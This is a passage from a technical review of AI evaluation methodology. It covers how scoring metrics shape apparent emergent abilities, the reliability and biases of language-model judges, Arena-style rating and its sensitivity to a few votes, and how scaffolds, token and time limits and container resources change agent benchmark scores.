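| 90% | 59.0% | 34.9% | 1.0 |
| 95% | 77.4% | 59.9% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95.1% | 90.4% | 0.1 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily as *p* rises, but accuracy on ten-token answers stays near zero and then climbs steeply. Poor resolution exaggerates the effect. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1% has a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, which would make the ability look absent.

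The researchers tested this on models from the GPT-3 family doing multiplication and addition. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance instead of accuracy, the sudden jumps became smooth improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on accuracy. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy.

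Later work disputes how far this explanation goes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared their scores with their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On MMLU and three other benchmarks, accuracy stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then gradually rose. When they rescored two of the multiple-choice benchmarks using the probability of the correct option, they found the same threshold. This is good evidence that learning on some tasks starts late, but not that scores jump suddenly when it does.

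The Brier score, the squared error of the model's probabilities, did improve before the threshold. Du and colleagues point out that this needn't mean the model was getting better at the task, so a smooth curve can be misleading too. On a four-option question, a model that switches from confident random guesses to equal probabilities for every option halves its expected error from 1.5 to 0.75 without learning any answers.

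*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared addition models trained with different random seeds. The models' results fell into separate clusters under exact match. The clusters remained when the researchers switched to a continuous score (the largest error on any single token), so all-or-nothing scoring alone can't explain them.

Researchers also disagree about how to recognise a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues base part of their case on an "emergence score", which divides the total improvement by the typical change from one model size to the next. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The emergence score here is 8.5, too low to count as emergence, although the last step is a large jump.

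*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) adds that the answer depends on what counts as mastering a task. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so exact match suits someone who needs correct sums. Someone forecasting the abilities of larger models would learn more from per-token error, which can show progress while accuracy is still close to zero.

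## Scoring by language-model judges and human votes

Many tasks, such as summarising an article or recommending a treatment, have no single correct output, so evaluators rely on human raters or language-model judges. A judge may check an output against a reference answer, rate it on a scale, or choose the better of two outputs. When judges disagree about whether an output matches a reference answer, rereading the output usually settles the disagreement. When they rate or compare open-ended outputs, reasonable judges may value different things, so the result depends on who judges.

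### Splitting a score into its sources

Researchers in education face the same problem when several examiners mark essays. Classical test theory puts all error into a single term. Generalizability theory instead splits it into variance components for sources such as raters, test items and occasions (*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, 2025).

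Anand applies the theory to AI systems, where a system is a model with a particular prompt configuration. The score of system *s* on item *i* from judge *j* in run *r* is

$$Y_{sijr} = \mu + a_s + b_i + g_j + c_{si} + c_{sj} + c_{ij} + c_{sij} + \text{noise}.$$

Here μ is the overall average, $a_s$ is the system's general quality, $b_i$ is how easy it is to score well on the item, and $g_j$ is the judge's leniency. The *c* terms are interactions. For example, $c_{si}$ is large when a system does unusually well on one item, and $c_{sj}$ is large when a judge gives one system's outputs unusually high scores. The last term is the variation between repeated runs.

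### Why more items cannot settle disagreements between judges

When the same judges score two systems on the same items, the item and judge terms cancel out of the difference, just as a template's common effect does. Only the terms that involve the system remain. With $n_i$ items, $n_j$ judges and $n_r$ runs, the error variance in one system's average is

$$\sigma_\delta^2 = \frac{\sigma_{sj}^2}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma_{si}^2}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma_{sij}^2 + \sigma_e^2/n_r}{n_i n_j},$$

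where $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance between runs and the other variances on the right belong to the interactions with the same subscripts. The error variance of the difference between the two systems is twice this amount.

Adding items shrinks every term except $\sigma_{sj}^2/n_j$. If a judge gives one system an extra 0.3 points on average because of its style, that bonus remains after 10,000 items. Only adding judges with different biases can average it out.

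The reliability of the design is the share of the variance in average scores that comes from real differences between systems:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_\delta^2}, \qquad\text{with the limit}\qquad \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}$$

for one judge and unlimited items. Researchers conventionally want a reliability of at least 0.8.

The limit applies to claims about how other judges would score the systems. If the question is only which system one particular judge prefers, that judge's preferences are part of what is being measured. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) points out that running one judge repeatedly with one prompt supports conclusions only about that judge and prompt. The tutorial also distinguishes this relative error, which affects comparisons between systems, from absolute error, which also includes how lenient the judges and prompts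 are and so matters when scores are compared with a fixed threshold.

A reliability figure from a single judge can also mislead. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gives an example in which a common reliability coefficient was 0.52 and would have been the same for a judge that made no errors. The coefficient mostly reflected the set of responses, because data from one judge with one prompt cannot show how much judges differ.

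### Four item sets and two panels

Anand collected about 350,000 judgments from up to nine judges, all using the same general scoring rubric to rate each output from 0 to 5. On the three public benchmarks, the outputs came from 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations). Anand sampled 42 of the 80 conversation questions in MT-Bench, 17 of the 500 prompts in Arena-Hard and 32 of the 805 in AlpacaEval 2. The fourth set was 30 items chosen because they had separated systems well in earlier tests.

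The table gives the reliability limit for a single judge drawn from each panel. The detectable differences are in points on the 0–5 scale, for one judge from the nine-judge panel and one run.

| Item set | Limit, nine judges | Limit, six current judges | Detectable difference, 30 items | Detectable difference, full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 0.63 | 0.54 (80 items) |
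| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 0.58 | 0.41 (805 items) |
| Screened items | 0.746 | 0.929 | 1.24 | 1.24 (30 items) |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 0.71 | 0.61 (500 items) |

The nine-judge panel includes a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one, and a second copy of another judge, served by a different provider. Anand added these three to study how judges vary and treats the six current judges as the main panel. With those six, three of the four sets pass 0.8, and MT-Bench narrowly misses it, with a 95% interval from 0.68 to 0.87. A reliability figure for a judged benchmark means little unless the evaluator says which judges it covers.

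The limit also rises when the systems differ widely in quality, because $\sigma_s^2$ is then large. Among ten current frontier models, differences between systems made up only 2.8% of the variance in MT-Bench scores, compared with 4.5% for all 42 systems. The share among frontier models was 15.7% on Arena-Hard, so Arena-Hard may be better for comparing leading models.

The screened items look worst on detectable difference only because systems' scores on them are more spread out. Average scores spanned 2.63 points on the screened set and 1.09 on MT-Bench. Relative to each set's spread, the screened items had the second-finest resolution of the four, after Arena-Hard.

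### How many judges and how many items

Anand's detectable difference is 1.96 standard errors of the difference, so a test has only about a 50% chance of detecting a true gap of that size. For 80% power, the gap must be 1.43 times as large, which raises the detectable difference on MT-Bench with 30 items from 0.63 points to about 0.90.

Anand's variance components for MT-Bench can be used to calculate the detectable difference for other designs. These figures use the nine-judge panel, one run and the 1.96 convention.

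| Judges | 30 items | 80 items | Unlimited items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Three judges with 30 items do better than one judge with unlimited items, and Anand concludes that evaluators should add judges before adding items. Anand reports that MT-Bench needs 25 judges to reach a reliability of 0.8 with 30 items, though it needs that many mostly because there are so few items. At 30 items, the system-by-item term alone accounts for nearly all the error that a reliability of 0.8 allows. With the full 80 questions, the same variance components imply that about five judges would be enough. When Anand searched for the best design for a given number of calls, the numbers of items and judges both rose as calls increased, from 30 items and four judges at 120 calls to 108 items and ten judges at 1,080.

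The judges should also be different models. The two copies of the same judge, run on different providers, disagreed very little. In a separate panel of five open-weight judges, judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, after adjusting for how each judge used the scale.

Many published improvements are smaller than these detectable differences. Anand found that the median gain on MT-Bench across 17 papers was 0.17 points on the 0–5 scale, and all 17 gains were below the 0.54 that one judge can detect with 80 items. The gains may be noise, but this comparison doesn't establish that, because the variance components come from systems built on 14 different models, whereas many papers compare a model with a modified version of itself. Two such versions probably share most of the traits that a judge rewards or penalizes, which would make $\sigma_{sj}^2$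 smaller.

High reliability doesn't guarantee that language-model judges are right. On SummEval, a set of summaries rated by experts, going from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959, but agreement with the experts' ranking (Kendall's τ) rose only from 0.596 to 0.710. Using human raters doesn't solve the problem. Relative to the real differences between systems, the experts disagreed with each other about particular systems roughly three to five times as much as the language-model judges did.

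### Rubrics and scales

The wording of the judge's task can matter as much as the number of judges. Anand rescored MT-Bench outputs using the benchmark's own template, 1–10 scale, and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. With the same 38 systems, 33 items and eight judges, the limit for one judge rose from 0.623 to 0.798 (coincidentally the same figure as for the six current judges with the general rubric). The number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 at 30 items fell from 18 to 3.

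The template, scale and reference answers changed together, so the experiment can't show which helped. The detectable difference at 30 items fell only slightly, from 0.61 to 0.56 points, with both scales converted to 0–5. Most of the gain in reliability therefore came from scores that spread the systems further apart.

*AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (Baek, Hur and Kim, 2026) found a much larger effect. Four open models recommended diabetes treatments for 16 invented patients, with and without reference documents. The same models then scored all the recommendations on seven questions, such as whether the dose was right. In one protocol, the judge received a rubric written for that patient and gave 0, 1 or 2 points for each required element. In the other, the judge chose a number from 0 to 100 without a patient-specific rubric.

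The average score on each question was between 74 and 78 without the rubric and between 27 and 66 with it. The largest drop, about 50 points, was on whether the treatment met South Korea's insurance rules, which the judges may not have known. The rubric also widened the score gap between recommendations made with and without reference documents, from 10 to 17 points without the rubric to 20 to 72 points with it. The gap grew by a factor of 1.76 to 5.10, depending on the question.

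The protocol also changed which model scored higher. Gemma-4's recommendations scored higher than Qwen-3.5's without the rubric, but lower on all seven questions with it.

The rubric version is more convincing on questions that depend on facts the judge lacks, but the study doesn't establish that it ranks models correctly, because clinicians did not score the same recommendations. Baek and colleagues also acknowledge that the rubric's content and the method of adding up points changed together. Wider score gaps improve resolution only if noise grows more slowly than the gaps. The standard deviation between repeated runs stayed near 3 points with Gemma-4 as the judge but rose from 5.7 to 12.6 with Nemotron.

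### Choosing between two outputs

Judges may agree more about which of two outputs is better than about what score each deserves. To test this, Anand had four judges compare 12 systems with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o mini, on 24 items. Each judge compared every pair twice in each order. Removing incomplete results left 11 systems and 19 items for the main analysis.

The reliability limit for one judge was 0.986, with a 95% interval from 0.934 to 1.000. It was this high partly because the systems were very unequal, winning from 10% to 87% of their comparisons. When Anand left out the models from 2023, the limit was still 0.954 to 0.974.

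Even with a limit this high, one judge can't detect small differences. With one judge, the detectable difference between two systems' win rates was 19.1 points at 30 items, 10.1 at 500 and 9.8 at 805. The published components suggest that the remaining error comes from the judge, although Anand attributes it to the number of items. Even with unlimited items, the detectable difference would be about 9.2 points. That figure relies on a rough estimate of judge disagreement, based on only four judges and 11 systems. Adding a second judge lowers the detectable difference at 500 items to 7.5 points.

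### The advantage of coming first

Pairwise judging adds another source of error, the order in which the outputs appear. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its output came first than when the same output came second. The median win-rate improvement in 53 published comparisons was 7.0 points, so an evaluator who always puts the new system first could produce an apparent gain of that size from order alone.

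Presenting every pair in both orders removes the advantage. If a system's win rate is *w* without the effect and coming first rather than second adds *b* points, then

$$\frac{(w + b/2) + (w - b/2)}{2} = w.$$

A judge that always picks the first output gives each system one win and one loss, which amounts to a tie.

Putting every system in the same position would not cancel the advantage when win rates were compared, because the advantage varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points, and reached 25 points for one of them. Randomising the order removes the bias on average but leaves some noise. If the bias is so strong that position often determines the verdict regardless of content, averaging the two orders still treats both systems equally, but their win rates move towards 50% and real differences become harder to see.

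Human voters don't necessarily share this bias. On Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare anonymous models, the model shown as "A" won 49.94% of 137,293 decisive votes (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026, *What Wins a Vote?*).

### Outputs too similar to compare

A preference between two outputs may be weak evidence about the models if another pair of outputs would have reversed it. Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Compare without Despair*, asked people to compare five pairs of summaries of the same news article, with each pair containing one summary from each model. Raters chose the same model in all five pairs only 46% of the time. This is compatible with a fairly strong preference, since a rater with an independent 86% chance of preferring one model's summary in each pair would choose that model all five times about 47% of the time.

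The researchers proposed a measure called separability to find the inputs on which preferences are likely to be consistent. They sample several outputs from each model and measure how similar they are in wording or meaning:

$$\delta_{A,B} = \max(\mathcal{A}_{A,A},\, \mathcal{A}_{B,B}) - \mathcal{A}_{A,B}.$$

Here $\mathcal{A}_{A,A}$ and $\mathcal{A}_{B,B}$ are the average similarities among each model's own outputs, and $\mathcal{A}_{A,B}$ is the average similarity between the two models' outputs. Separability is low when the two models write nearly the same thing, or when each model's outputs vary so much that neither has a recognisable style.

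In 600 sets of human ratings, most sets with a separability below 0.2 were inconsistent, compared with fewer than half at about 0.4. Language-model judges showed a similar pattern, so using them instead of human raters doesn't solve the problem.

Ghosh and colleagues suggest giving separable inputs more weight in a rating. With their settings, a comparison at a separability of 0.1 counts about 28% as much as one at 0.4, and a comparison at 0.7 counts 172% as much. In a small pilot, this narrowed the gaps between the models' ratings. But if two models write nearly identical summaries of most news articles, the weighting discounts useful evidence that a buyer could choose either. It is safer to use separability to decide which inputs need several pairs of outputs instead of one.

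### Turning votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, shows users two anonymous answers to their own prompt and asks which is better. No user compares every model, so the site uses the Bradley–Terry model to combine the votes. It gives each model a rating *R* and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}.$$

A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%, and a lead of 400 points means 91%. The software chooses the ratings that make the observed votes most probable. With these ratings, each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Surprising votes therefore have the most influence. A model that loses when it had a 95% chance of winning falls 0.95 wins short of expectation, compared with 0.5 if it loses to an equally rated model.

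Small rating gaps take many votes to establish. A model with a 10-point lead wins 51.4% of the time, and detecting that lead with 80% power takes about 9,500 head-to-head votes, if none are ties. Arena lists a model after at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. A thousand votes against equally strong opponents whose ratings are already known would give a 95% interval of about ±22 points.

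LMArena now publishes a rank interval for each model, calculated from overlaps between models' confidence intervals rather than from pairwise tests. The site previously showed only the best rank in that interval, which favoured new models because their confidence intervals were wide. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) also records a July 2025 change that widened the intervals and produced more ties by giving more weight to rarely seen matchups.

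### How a few votes can change the leader

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model ranks first. There are too many combinations to try them all, so they estimated each vote's effect on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ratings.

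In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview into first place, replacing GPT-4-0125-preview. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a model ranked below 40th, and unexpected results like these move a Bradley–Terry rating most.

| Dataset | Who judged | Votes removed | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 | 57,477 |
| Chatbot Arena | Language models | 9 | 49,938 |
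| Vision Arena | People | 28 | 29,845 |
| Search Arena | People | 61 | 24,469 |
| MT-Bench | Language models | 40 | 2,400 |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 | 3,355 |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more stable because it uses expert raters and carefully written questions. But it also compares only six models, so a wider gap between the top two may explain its stability just as well.

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the search to reversing and adding votes. On the same 57,477 votes, its method changed the leader by removing five votes, reversing three or adding nine. Both teams' searches are approximate and may miss smaller sets, so their different removal counts, two and five, do not contradict each other.

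These are worst cases. In the later study, removing or changing random votes hardly affected the ranking. If two votes out of 57,477 can reverse the order of two models, the simplest conclusion is that the data never separated them, as when two models differ by one question on a benchmark. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tested how many changes it took to move the lower-ranked model's confidence interval entirely above the other's. This took about 13 times as many changes on average as reversing the order, but on several datasets it still took less than 5% of the votes. Worst cases matter for security because someone trying to manipulate a leaderboard would choose the most influential votes.

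### Changing the rating model

The basic Bradley–Terry model does not account for ties. Arena's original method counts a tie as half a win for each side. Other statistical models, such as those *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes, give ties their own probability, which is highest when two language models are close in strength. The choice may matter little overall. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), ratings from almost 1.8 million votes had a correlation of 0.999 with ratings from the decisive votes alone, although models with similar ratings could still change places.

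A more basic assumption is that all models fit on one scale. If voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of ratings can represent their preferences. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) cites several studies that found such cycles in the choices of language-model judges. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) warns that forcing cyclic preferences into a single order can distort the ranking.

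Adjusting for style has the largest documented effect. LMSYS (2024), the group that created Chatbot Arena, introduced an adjustment for answer length and formatting, and it has been the default on Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). The adjustment adds the difference in each style feature to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta_f\Big),$$

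where σ converts the total into a probability, θ is a model's rating on an unscaled version of the same scale, $\Delta_f$ is how much more of feature *f* A's answer has, and $\gamma_f$ is that feature's association with winning. The adjusted rating estimates how often a model would win if both answers had the same style.

Turning on the adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th on Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026. In a separate analysis of past votes, Zilinskas and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the use of bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning, equivalent to about 30 rating points. When they also adjusted for length, vocabulary and sentence structure, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten ranks.

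These changes don't show which ranking is better. Bold text may sway voters regardless of content, or better models may organise their answers more clearly, in which case the adjustment removes real differences in quality. The researchers compared each ranking with Epoch AI's capability index for 38 models. The rank correlation was 0.717 for the unadjusted ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after the full adjustment. The unadjusted ranking agreed slightly better than the formatting-adjusted one with all seven capability benchmarks they checked, but none of the differences was clearly larger than chance would produce. They recommend publishing both rankings. Finding out which is closer to quality would require changing the formatting of answers while keeping their content the same, then measuring how the votes change.

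## Scaffolds, computing resources and model providers

An agent's success depends on much besides the model. Answering a multiple-choice question takes little more than the prompt, but an agent that repairs a program may read files, install packages and run tests for hours. The scaffold supplies the tools, feeds their output back to the model, trims the conversation when it grows too long and controls when the attempt ends. The evaluator limits time and tokens. The agent's commands run on a machine with limited memory, and the model runs on a provider's servers. An attempt can fail because the model misdiagnosed the bug, the agent ran out of time or memory, or the connection to the provider dropped. Unless the evaluator separates these failures, they all count as zero, so the agent's score reflects the performance of the whole system.

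### What changing the scaffold does

Coding scaffolds, which many papers call harnesses, differ greatly. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared three. One, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a single tool, a command line, and sends about 800 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every step. Claude Code has separate tools for searching and editing files, compresses long conversations automatically and sends 16,600 tokens with every step. OpenCode sends 7,000.

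Epoch AI reports that switching only the scaffold changes scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Some published gaps are far larger. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with the SWE-Agent scaffold and 34% with HAL Generalist, while the gap for o4-mini was almost 48 points.

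Gaps this large may partly reflect how well the adapter connects the scaffold to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a set of command-line problems. They limited each attempt to 15 minutes.

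| Scaffold | Pass rate, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Pass rate, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |

The largest gap in pass rates, 8 points, is a difference of four tasks. An exact test on 50 tasks needs a gap of at least 12 points for statistical significance, so none of the observed differences is significant. Large differences are still possible, since the 95% interval for the 8-point gap runs from 0 to 18 points. The paper's breakdown of failures lists 17 successes for Goose with MiniMax, but the 38% pass rate implies 19.

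The fortyfold difference in tokens probably comes largely from how the scaffolds count them. With Qwen, Goose's total averages about 750 tokens per turn, less than the instructions alone that mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal scaffold, sends with each step. Agents normally resend the whole conversation every turn, so Goose's figure probably leaves out most of the repeated text. Vats and Golev mention token accounting as one possible cause of the gap but consider the ratio robust.

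Such errors also affect published costs. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated the costs of runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and found one published figure 11.7 times too high, apparently because the logs counted cached tokens twice.

### Changing the scaffold or just running it again

Most scaffold studies run each combination once, so they can't separate the effect of the scaffold from random variation between runs. Liu and Han ran seven models in all three scaffolds on the 45 hardest usable tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and repeated many of these runs unchanged to control for that variation. They also tested four of the models on 445 of the remaining tasks.

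On the hard tasks, repeating a run changed a median of 13% of results. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%. The table shows some of the pass rates, with two figures for each combination that Liu and Han ran twice.

| Model and tasks | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, 445 tasks | 78.2% | 79.3% | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 445 tasks | 82.7%, 84.0% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 82.9%, 84.3% |
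| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 45 hard tasks | 24, 23 passed | 21, 20 passed | 27, 27 passed |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 391 tasks | 95.1% | 93.1% | 93.4% |

A single run can give a misleading comparison of scaffolds, as it did with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In the first run on the 445 tasks, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, which was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

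Qwen3.8-27B's 8-to-9-point deficit in OpenCode is more convincing, partly because a possible cause is visible in the logs. When a response hits the limit on output length, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode doesn't. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed. When Liu and Han reran the affected tasks with a higher limit, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. This rise is consistent with the explanation but could still be due to chance (p = 0.076).

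With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks. This is weaker evidence because it is the largest gap in 21 comparisons on a set of only 45 tasks, and the gap was under 2 points on the larger set.

Switching among these three mature products usually changed a model's score by no more than a few points. The larger gaps found elsewhere involve other scaffolds, some of them less suited to the benchmark. The choice of scaffold also affected cost, by an amount that again depended on the model. For the same tasks, the most expensive scaffold cost 8% more than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5 and three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash.

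### A common scaffold or one for each model

An evaluator can run every model in the same scaffold or run each in the one that suits it best. Suppose model A scores 60% in a common scaffold and 64% in its developer's scaffold, while model B scores 52% and 67%. A leads by 8 points in the common scaffold, but B leads by 3 when each model runs in its developer's scaffold.

Testing models in a common scaffold shows which does better when the rest of the setup is the same. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent usually enough for comparing models, and warns that customising the scaffold for each model risks tuning it to the benchmark. Testing models in their developers' own products shows what a customer can get today, or how far the best systems have come. Evaluators looking for dangerous capabilities have a similar reason to use the strongest scaffold available.

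A common scaffold isn't neutral, because it may suit some models better than others. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on the recorded work of one scaffold lost up to 29 points when they moved to another. The model-by-procedure interaction described at the start therefore applies here too. If every model runs in every scaffold with the same number of repeats, it can be measured directly. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, splits the total variation in scores into sums of squares for the model, the scaffold, their interaction and the repeated runs, and defines the scaffold's share as

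$$\frac{SS_{\text{scaffold}} + SS_{\text{model×scaffold}}}{SS_{\text{total}}}.$$

A large scaffold share may be harmless for a ranking if it comes almost entirely from the first term.

*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models in five scaffolds on 156 cases about banks' duties to their customers. Qwen3.8-flash-next had the highest compliance rate of the four when a reviewer step checked its work (93.6%) and the lowest when it could find the rules only by searching (82.1%). This drop is statistically significant, but the changes in rank are less certain because neighbouring models' confidence intervals overlap. A test for an interaction between model and scaffold across all the models gave p = 0.07.

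The broadest comparison suggests that models affect scores more than scaffolds do. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, testing each model in both a common scaffold, Terminus-2, and its developer's own scaffold. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, the models' effects spanned 45.1 points and the scaffolds' effects spanned 8.7.

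That ratio of 5.2 depends on the choice of models, which ranged from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6. A scaffold effect of several points is small compared with the gap between those two models' scores, but larger than many gaps at the top of a leaderboard. The design also can't show whether Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, would have helped a Claude model, because each company's scaffold ran only with that company's models.

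*Harness-Bench* (2026), which tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks, gives mixed support for the common claim, also made by Epoch AI, that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. Stronger models varied less between scaffolds when a score of 0.8 on a task counted as success (correlation −0.73), but not when only full marks counted (+0.16).

*Harness-Bench* also measures the gain from choosing a scaffold for each model instead of one for all models, using tasks that played no part in the choice. Prompt templates chosen for each model should likewise be tested on tasks that were not used to choose them.

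### Token and time limits

A limit on output length can determine which model scores highest, even without a scaffold. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) tested four open models with limits of 64 to 4,096 tokens per answer and counted every unfinished answer as wrong. On GSM8K with a 256-token limit, LLaMA-3.3 70B beat GPT-OSS 20B by 62.4% to 48.6%. With 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS scored highest of the four, at 94.9%.

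Some of these reversals reflect how often each model finishes within the token limit rather than how well it reasons. On MATH-500 with a limit of 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS scored highest on the full set, with 71%, but Qwen-3 32B scored highest on the problems that all four models finished, with 86.7%. Those problems were probably easier than average, so the second ranking is not a reliable measure of reasoning either. The study's limits are also much tighter than evaluators would normally give a reasoning model. Even at the highest limit, Qwen-3 was cut off on 59.7% of GPQA Diamond questions.

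Evaluations of agents more often limit time. OWE-Bench has 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, and gives agents 4 to 18 hours for each. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) ran six models with limits as short as 1/128 of the full time. A score of 0% means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100% means reaching an estimate of the best attainable result. The table shows four of the models.

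| Share of the full time limit | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/128 | 2.9% | 2.3% | 8.1% | 6.7% |
| 1/32 | 9.0% | 4.9% | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| 1/8 | 22.1% | 14.4% | 27.6% | 26.6% |
| 1/4 | 34.1% | 21.4% | 32.3% | 32.1% |
| 1/2 | 43.5% | 31.6% | 38.6% | 37.2% |
| Full | 54.6% | 41.6% | 44.2% | 41.2% |

Astra leads Fable by 5 to 7 points at every time limit up to an eighth of the full limit, but Fable leads by 10 points at the full limit. The 95% interval for Fable's lead is 3.7 to 17.1 points, so the order at the full limit is fairly secure.

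Cole and colleagues' choice of tasks may have widened the gap. They rejected tasks that frontier agents already did well on, and they calibrated the difficulty with Astra but not Fable 5.2. This is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though, because they also calibrated with Opus 5.5, which still gained 10.0 points when given the full time instead of half, compared with 5.6 for Astra.

The winner also depends on which resource the evaluator holds equal. At every token count that Astra's runs reached, Astra scored higher than Fable. At the full time limit, Fable scored higher, but it used 211 million tokens per attempt to Astra's 89 million. Fable's attempts still cost less, at an average of $105 compared with $235 for Astra's, because its tokens were cheaper.

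A time limit can change an agent's result even if the agent never reaches it. Cole and colleagues told Opus 5.5 that it had either four or eight hours for two tasks. With eight hours, it scored 14.3 points higher on aircraft design and 7.1 points higher on forecasting storm surges, although about four fifths of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours. Opus adjusts its pace to the limit early in the run. The aircraft task allowed twelve test flights, and Opus used them up faster when told it had less time. GLM-5.3 worked for the same length of time and scored the same on the aircraft task whether it had eight hours or sixteen.

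This restricts what evaluators can learn by applying a stricter limit to old recordings. *AlphaDiana* (2026) rescored recorded attempts at reasoning problems under 17 shorter time limits, counting late answers as wrong. In 35 of 36 combinations of model, system and benchmark, some shorter limit kept at least 99% of the original accuracy. Such rescoring shows which answers a stricter limit would have excluded, but not how an agent would have worked if it had been told about that limit, and for Opus on the aircraft task the difference was large.

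Time limits can also make a slow scaffold look less capable than it is. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou et al., 2026) found that more than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 had run out of time. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2 at the standard limit, but most of that gap disappeared with up to 32 times as long. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex's advantage was therefore mostly speed, which matters to a customer who is waiting but is little evidence of which problems the system can solve.

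Some time limits have little effect. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) reports that only 3.8% of runs reached its five-hour limit. Those runs averaged 20.7 points, compared with 33.2 for the others. If the interrupted runs had done as well as the rest, the overall average would have risen by only about half a point. The share of runs that reached the limit varied between scaffolds, from 0.3% for OpenHands to 5.7% for OpenClaw.

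### The machine

Agents usually work inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files and a share of a computer's memory and processors. The system reserves a guaranteed allocation for the container and kills the container if it exceeds a hard limit. If the two are set to the same value, a brief spike in memory use can end an attempt that was going well.

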